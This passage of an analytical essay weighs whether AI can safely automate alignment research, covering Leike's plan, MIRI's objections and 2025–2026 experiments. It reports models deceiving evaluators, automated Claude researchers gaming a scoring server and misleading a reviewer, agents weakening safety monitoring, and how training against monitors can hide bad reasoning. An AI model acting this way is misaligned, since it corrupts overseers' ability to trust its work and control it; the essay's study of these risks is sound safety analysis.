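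When OpenAI adopted Leike's plan in August 2022, it conceded the same risk, that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case they wouldn't be much help. Leike had earlier admitted that a closely related system might speed up AI progress more than alignment, which is also Soares's objection. The plan's supporters knew about both dangers, but thought they were less likely than MIRI did.

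### Dividing the work into small tasks

When AXRP host Daniel Filan asked whether a creative, goal-directed AI that understands misalignment would be inherently dangerous, Leike called it "an empirical question". Nobody knows in what order AI will gain its skills, so he wanted to measure them. Developers could test how well a model can lie or copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps with research.

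Leike also doubted that the AI would need long-term goals, because researchers could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and combine the results. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires some idea of the whole project. Leike replied that researchers could describe the project in their instructions. They could train the AI on whether each suggestion looked good to them, without waiting years to see which ones worked. An AI trained this way might be a less capable researcher, but it wouldn't have to compete with commercial products.

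Barnett and Gillen considered a similar idea, an imagined assistant that quickly does four hours' worth of human work and then reports back. To get thirty times as much done, a researcher working twelve hours a day would need 360 hours of work from it each day, or 90 tasks, which leaves eight minutes to understand each result and set the next task. If the researcher erases the assistant's memory after each task, it spends the whole four hours catching up. If it keeps its memory, it is no longer really limited to four hours of work, because it can plan over much longer periods.

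The point about memory looks weaker now, because a language model can read a project's notes far faster than a scientist could, and people can read the notes too. The eight-minute limit still applies, however.

Companies have also moved away from the kind of training Leike described. In *Alignment is not solved* he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results, had become far more important since 2022. He had not been sure that models would stay aligned under this training, since it might produce models that pursue goals of their own and hide them. By 2026 his confidence came mostly from how such models behaved in tests, and much less from keeping their tasks short.

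Wiblin asked what would happen if breaking out of the lab turned out to be easier than aligning AI. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that models would do a lot of useful work first. He added that ordinary computer security would eventually stop being enough, and developers would then have to show that a model didn't want to escape. If capabilities got well ahead of alignment, he wanted the leading companies to work together and slow down. That would require some of the coordination MIRI is asking for.

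### Christiano's two estimates

Paul Christiano, whose work on RLHF gives him some stake in the plan, replied to MIRI's view in the comments on Leike's 2022 proposal. He said Yudkowsky was confident that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would already be trying to kill people, but had never really explained why. He added that related predictions had aged badly. A decade earlier, for example, Yudkowsky had said that getting an AI to understand human language was a very hard problem. By 2022 language models did it quite well, and they were far from able to kill everyone.

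Yudkowsky's remarks to Ngo are more qualified than this description. He allowed that a weaker or narrower AI might be safe, but he didn't think a safe one could do enough.

Christiano thought language models would become extremely helpful with alignment well before they became very frightening. But he saw a roughly 50% chance that AI would overtake people at improving AI before it made comparable progress on alignment. So he largely agreed with Leike that useful help would come before danger, but took Soares's worry about capabilities seriously. He thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as people doing the research themselves.

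Another reader guessed that people would get five to ten years or more of useful alignment work from AI before it began to deceive them.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Deception appeared sooner than that reader expected, at least in tests. Leike recounts in *Alignment is not solved* that OpenAI's o1 deceived people at high rates in evaluations, that its successor o3 lied a lot, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception, but Anthropic removed most of it before release. Claude was becoming a useful research assistant during the same period. None of these models was known to be hiding a long-term plan, the kind of deception MIRI fears most.

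Results on the audits that Leike relies on then improved quickly, and by his account OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. He concluded that simple changes to training are very effective. But he also wrote that making an evil but equally capable version of Claude would be "pretty easy". This suggests that developers can steer today's models well, but not that the good behaviour would survive a large increase in ability.

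AI now helps with research too, including by writing code for Leike's team, which uses Claude. Soares expected AI to help with capabilities long before alignment, but much of the help came to both at once, because both kinds of researcher need code and experiments. Results have been closer to his prediction on tasks with no clear test of success, where Leike's team made little progress during 2025. Leike replied that deciding what to try takes up only a small part of his researchers' time. That part would still limit them once AI did everything else. If it took 5% of their time, they could work at most twenty times faster.

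AI has also begun to automate capabilities research, and Leike says AI has started to improve itself. Christiano considered the outcome on this point a coin toss, and it is still undecided.

In 2026 AI solved several major open problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky had allowed for that, but he had been thinking of a shallow system that knew little besides mathematics, and some of these results came from general-purpose models that also write AI code. This is evidence that an AI can do outstanding intellectual work, and some of the work he considered especially dangerous, without trying to take over the world.

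Dangerous skills have grown as well. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Leike had named breaking through security as one of the main abilities to compare with research skill, and in 2023 GPT-4 couldn't do it. The useful work came before this ability, as he predicted, but not by many years. Breaking into a network is still a long way from overpowering humanity, but developers can now rely less on a model being unable to escape and have to rely more on it not trying.

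In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. The behaviour resembles what Barnett and Gillen describe, in which a system pursuing a result treats a safeguard as one more obstacle. It doesn't require hostility or show that the agents had a larger aim. But an automated alignment researcher with the same habit could do serious damage while trying to finish its work.

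### What could settle the question

AI has already done useful alignment research without causing a catastrophe, so the broadest version of MIRI's view, that any AI able to help would already be deadly, is wrong. The narrower version is about an AI that could do nearly all of the work, which nobody has built. At OpenAI in August 2026, agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour. Even if an agent got as much done in a day as a person, AI would be doing only about three-quarters of the work. On the same assumption, a thirtyfold speed-up would take 29 agent days for each human day.

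More good behaviour from today's models won't change Soares's mind, since he expects to see it before the sharp left turn. Yudkowsky's guess about timing is easier to test. If AI stays near the human level for much longer than five years without becoming catastrophic, that should count against his guess, although people will disagree about when the five years began. An AI that did 97% of alignment research for years without causing a disaster would be strong evidence against Barnett and Gillen, but people would have to risk the disaster to get that evidence.

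Looking inside the models might provide evidence more safely. Leike told Wiblin that researchers could search a model for signs of deception or plans to escape. If tools known to detect such signs found none, that would be some evidence that the model was aligned. Researchers would have to avoid training the model to pass the search, since that would probably make the tools useless. But Soares's first obstacle applies to research on models' internals too, because he expects people to learn from it how to make AI more powerful before they learn what the AI wants.

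## Can people judge alignment research done by an AI?

Even if an AI can do useful alignment research and has no wish to harm anyone, Leike's plan fails if people can't tell its good work from its bad work. Leike thinks they can, because judging whether work is good (evaluation) is usually easier than producing it (generation). For example, checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour. His plan relies on human evaluation both to train the AI and to pick out the best of the many ideas it produces.

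### Why MIRI expects checking to fail

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, that people can't check the work of an AI that is smarter than they are in the relevant field. The AI considers options that wouldn't occur to them, and its plans take effect in a world nobody fully understands. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold because they don't know the physics.

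He adds that an AI that understands its situation can choose its answers to deceive people, including about how intelligent it is. He therefore thinks that if an AI's plan is powerful enough to save the world, people won't be able to make sure the plan is safe by checking it first.

Leike is asking only for an AI of about human level, whose reasoning other researchers should be able to follow. That weakens the air-conditioner comparison, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about deception. Yudkowsky points out that you couldn't fully check even the plans of a hostile human as clever as you are.

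Soares worries more about institutions. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, his second obstacle is that officials can't tell real solutions from fake ones without a mature science of how AI minds work. He imagines that the world has halted AI progress and officials must decide who may continue. He thinks they might cope if they had such a science. Several teams would have shown they understood existing AIs, for example by predicting strange failures before anyone observed them, and officials could follow the scientists' consensus.

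Soares expects a messier situation, in which one company points out how rarely its AI says bad words, another reports that its AI can't yet deceive people, and a third promises to set its AIs to work on alignment. Officials would have to keep refusing people with money and status without knowing what a real solution looks like, and he thinks they basically couldn't. An automated researcher could make the officials' job harder by producing many more plausible proposals.

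### The argument under Leike's post

When Leike published his plan in 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth raised an objection based on Goodhart's law in the comments on LessWrong. Under this law, a measure stops tracking what people meant it to measure when they optimise it hard. If developers reward an AI for research that looks good to a reviewer, they also reward it for research that fools the reviewer. Wentworth concluded that evaluation isn't really easier than generation when this is the main problem.

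Christiano replied that how easily people can judge research depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he said, people can recognise good work far more easily than they can produce it. In some other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and he placed alignment somewhere in between. Wentworth answered that checking is easy where people have precise definitions of what they are studying, which alignment lacks. Christiano thought people could also recognise a good definition more easily than they could invent one.

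Another reader illustrated the worry with numbers. Suppose a reviewer would find 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals promising, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would actually work. A promising proposal picked at random has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of working, or about one in 10³⁰. Leike had suggested asking for as many as a million ideas and keeping the best. But a million random picks would have only about a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of including one that works, and choosing the most persuasive one wouldn't help, because persuasiveness doesn't show which proposals work. The AI would have to aim at the truth for some reason other than human approval, which the reader thought developers might plausibly achieve.

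More careful checking would let through fewer proposals that are convincing but don't work. One commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might pass a quick check during training, that only 2¹⁵⁰ would still convince Christiano after five years of study, and that only one in 2⁵⁰ of those would work.

Christiano objected that this kind of counting would apply equally to human proposals. It would imply that nearly everything people wrote that looked like good alignment research was persuasive and wrong, which he thought was only partly true. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but he thought doing good work soon becomes easier if the review is long and includes well-informed critics.

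Wentworth answered that people who write a proposal can observe their own thinking and trust the process that led to it. Someone else pointed out that people may make honest mistakes in their proposals, but are unlikely to have selected a proposal for looking safe when it isn't.

The numbers are invented, so we can't use the example to estimate how often an AI's proposals would be right. Christiano is also correct that the number of possible documents is little evidence of what a particular author will write. But his reply doesn't explain the difference between authors. Reviewers rely on a colleague's honesty as well as their own judgement, and they have less reason to rely on the honesty of an AI trained for approval.

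Leike distinguished two versions of his claim. The strong version is that people would never accept a bad proposal. Rejecting some good ones would matter less, since the AI could produce more. If the strong version were true, RLHF might be enough to build the first AI helper, but he thought it was probably false. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic that this was true, and thought it could be enough to supervise even superhuman alignment research.

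Leike also warned that if evaluating alignment research isn't easier than doing it, people are in "pretty big trouble" anyway, because nobody could convince others to adopt a good human proposal. A critic replied that people are more likely to be convinced too easily, by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Cryptography has a long history of such mistakes. Leike's warning is a good reason to improve evaluation whoever does the research, but it doesn't show that people can already evaluate an AI's work well enough.

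### Some research is easier to check

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorted research by how people check it. The easiest kind to check aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests. Ordinary empirical science is harder because people must interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. Conceptual research is hardest because people think and argue about a question, and no experiment then shows who was right.

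Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of judging. They have a much weaker record on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy. Alignment has conceptual questions too, including which dangers to prepare for and whether all the evidence together shows that a new system is safe.

He proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on AI-assisted evaluation or on how models behave in situations people can't easily judge. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances. Soares and Yudkowsky think people need a much deeper understanding of intelligence, so they would expect conceptual research, the hardest kind, to matter sooner. But work on a theory of intelligence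 could be partly empirical, since Soares's own test of understanding, predicting an AI's failures in advance, is an experiment.

Carlsmith also points out that companies need to solve similar evaluation problems to automate other sciences and AI development. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to work on these problems, though the solutions may come too late for alignment.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

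Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, in which copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one, used research with a number that should improve. The weak model stood in for people, who may someday have to train an AI smarter than themselves. The number was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's score, *c* is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers, and *s* is the strong model's score when it learns only from the weak model's supervision. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% after learning from correct answers and 75% after learning from weak supervision, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

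*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, describes the set-up in detail. The researchers used two small models, one about eight times the size of the other, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The copies of Claude ran their own experiments and shared results on a forum. They couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

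The copies of Claude scored 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, while the people, who had tuned four existing methods, scored 0.23. The copies did best when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as looking at the strong model's internals. Without those suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Making them follow a fixed research procedure hurt their progress.

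The copies also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one copy found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak model. On programming problems, a copy could run the code to see whether it worked. Some copies worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score changed. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

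A harder test set didn't always expose the cheating, because some of the shortcuts worked there too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying each method on new datasets. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where its score was about twice the best human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse. The team also tried one idea, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's full-scale training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. This doesn't rule out better results later, since the team tested only that idea and used a simple way of scoring it.

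The experiment gives Leike's view some direct support. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying Claude's methods than they would have spent inventing them. But they had a reliable score, and they still needed to inspect the methods to interpret some of the results. They also expect that automated researchers will produce methods people can't easily verify if developers reward them only for results.

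The August follow-up by Chen and colleagues used stronger safeguards. Each automated researcher had to describe its method before seeing the result, and a separate AI compared the description with the code. The automated researchers never saw the final test, which used a different set of questions about the same failing. The top method beat the untrained model on that test for all ten failings. Improvements from optimising for a single public test didn't carry over, so people had to choose several good tests.

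The comparison with human researchers favors the AI because its score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while each person had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

One of the smaller experiments came close to what Leike proposes. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failings, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The experiment shows that a weaker model can help correct known faults in a stronger one, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

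A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, the AI researcher resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned method. The figure includes only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that the AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Fuzzy tasks

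The most important decisions in alignment research, such as choosing a promising research question, are often fuzzy tasks, meaning that they have no crisp test of success. Leike's team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and his *Alignment is not solved* calls automated alignment research itself "a hard fuzzy task". His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which his team had correct answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods had little to improve.

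Leike suggested several ways around the problem. Researchers can turn more of alignment into measurable tasks, using PGR or automated audits. Where there is no obvious measure, they can write criteria, let the AI optimise for them, and revise them when it finds loopholes. They can also train models on examples of good research judgement, or let models try many things, keep the most interesting findings, and have the models replicate them repeatedly.

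These methods could get a lot of useful work out of an AI with poor judgement. But somebody still has to decide whether the criteria measure the right thing and which findings matter. Repeating an experiment exposes lucky results but not mistakes in its design.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains how using AI to do alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI sabotages the work. It focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Training an AI for human approval on those tasks leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for deception.

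Agreement among many papers by copies of one AI may also be much weaker evidence than it looks, because the copies share their training and are likely to share assumptions. If ten studies of a secretly dangerous model each have a 50% chance of wrongly clearing it, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in a thousand. If the studies all depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could still be 50%.

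Scientists usually correct such errors over time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. This is similar to Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI-assisted evaluation already solves the problem. Dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones helps if people can make the smaller ones more reliably, but some will still be matters of opinion. Existing methods also don't show how to combine the smaller judgements when their errors are correlated. They propose testing possible solutions on questions that experts can answer but the human judges can't. This would provide evidence on Leike's weaker claim without requiring anyone to trust a superhuman AI.

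### Looking beyond the finished work

People can also judge research by how the AI produced it. Chen and colleagues' monitor read the AI's written reasoning as well as its code, and the AI had openly planned some of its cheating in that reasoning. This method works only while the reasoning reveals what the AI is doing.

Developers could spoil this evidence by training on it. Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin* that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect. If a monitor stopped finding bad plans after such training, the AI might only have learned to hide them. One precaution is to use the model's reasoning to find problems without training the model to make that reasoning look better. Chen and colleagues scanned the reasoning after each run and threw out the methods that involved cheating.

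Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. Carlsmith thinks automated researchers could plausibly improve the tools for this quite a lot, which would help people decide how far to trust an AI on questions they can't judge themselves. But he warns that an AI trying to deceive people might interfere with the evidence if it could manipulate its own internal states.

Yudkowsky is less hopeful. He argues that people could discover that a moderately capable AI is plotting against them and still not know how to build a more powerful one that isn't. The discovery would still be useful for Leike's plan, because a company could stop relying on that AI's research.

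Soares wanted officials to rely on scientists who understood AI minds well enough to predict their failures, which is a higher standard than being able to catch an AI's plot. He wrote in 2023 that the field mostly lacked that kind of understanding.
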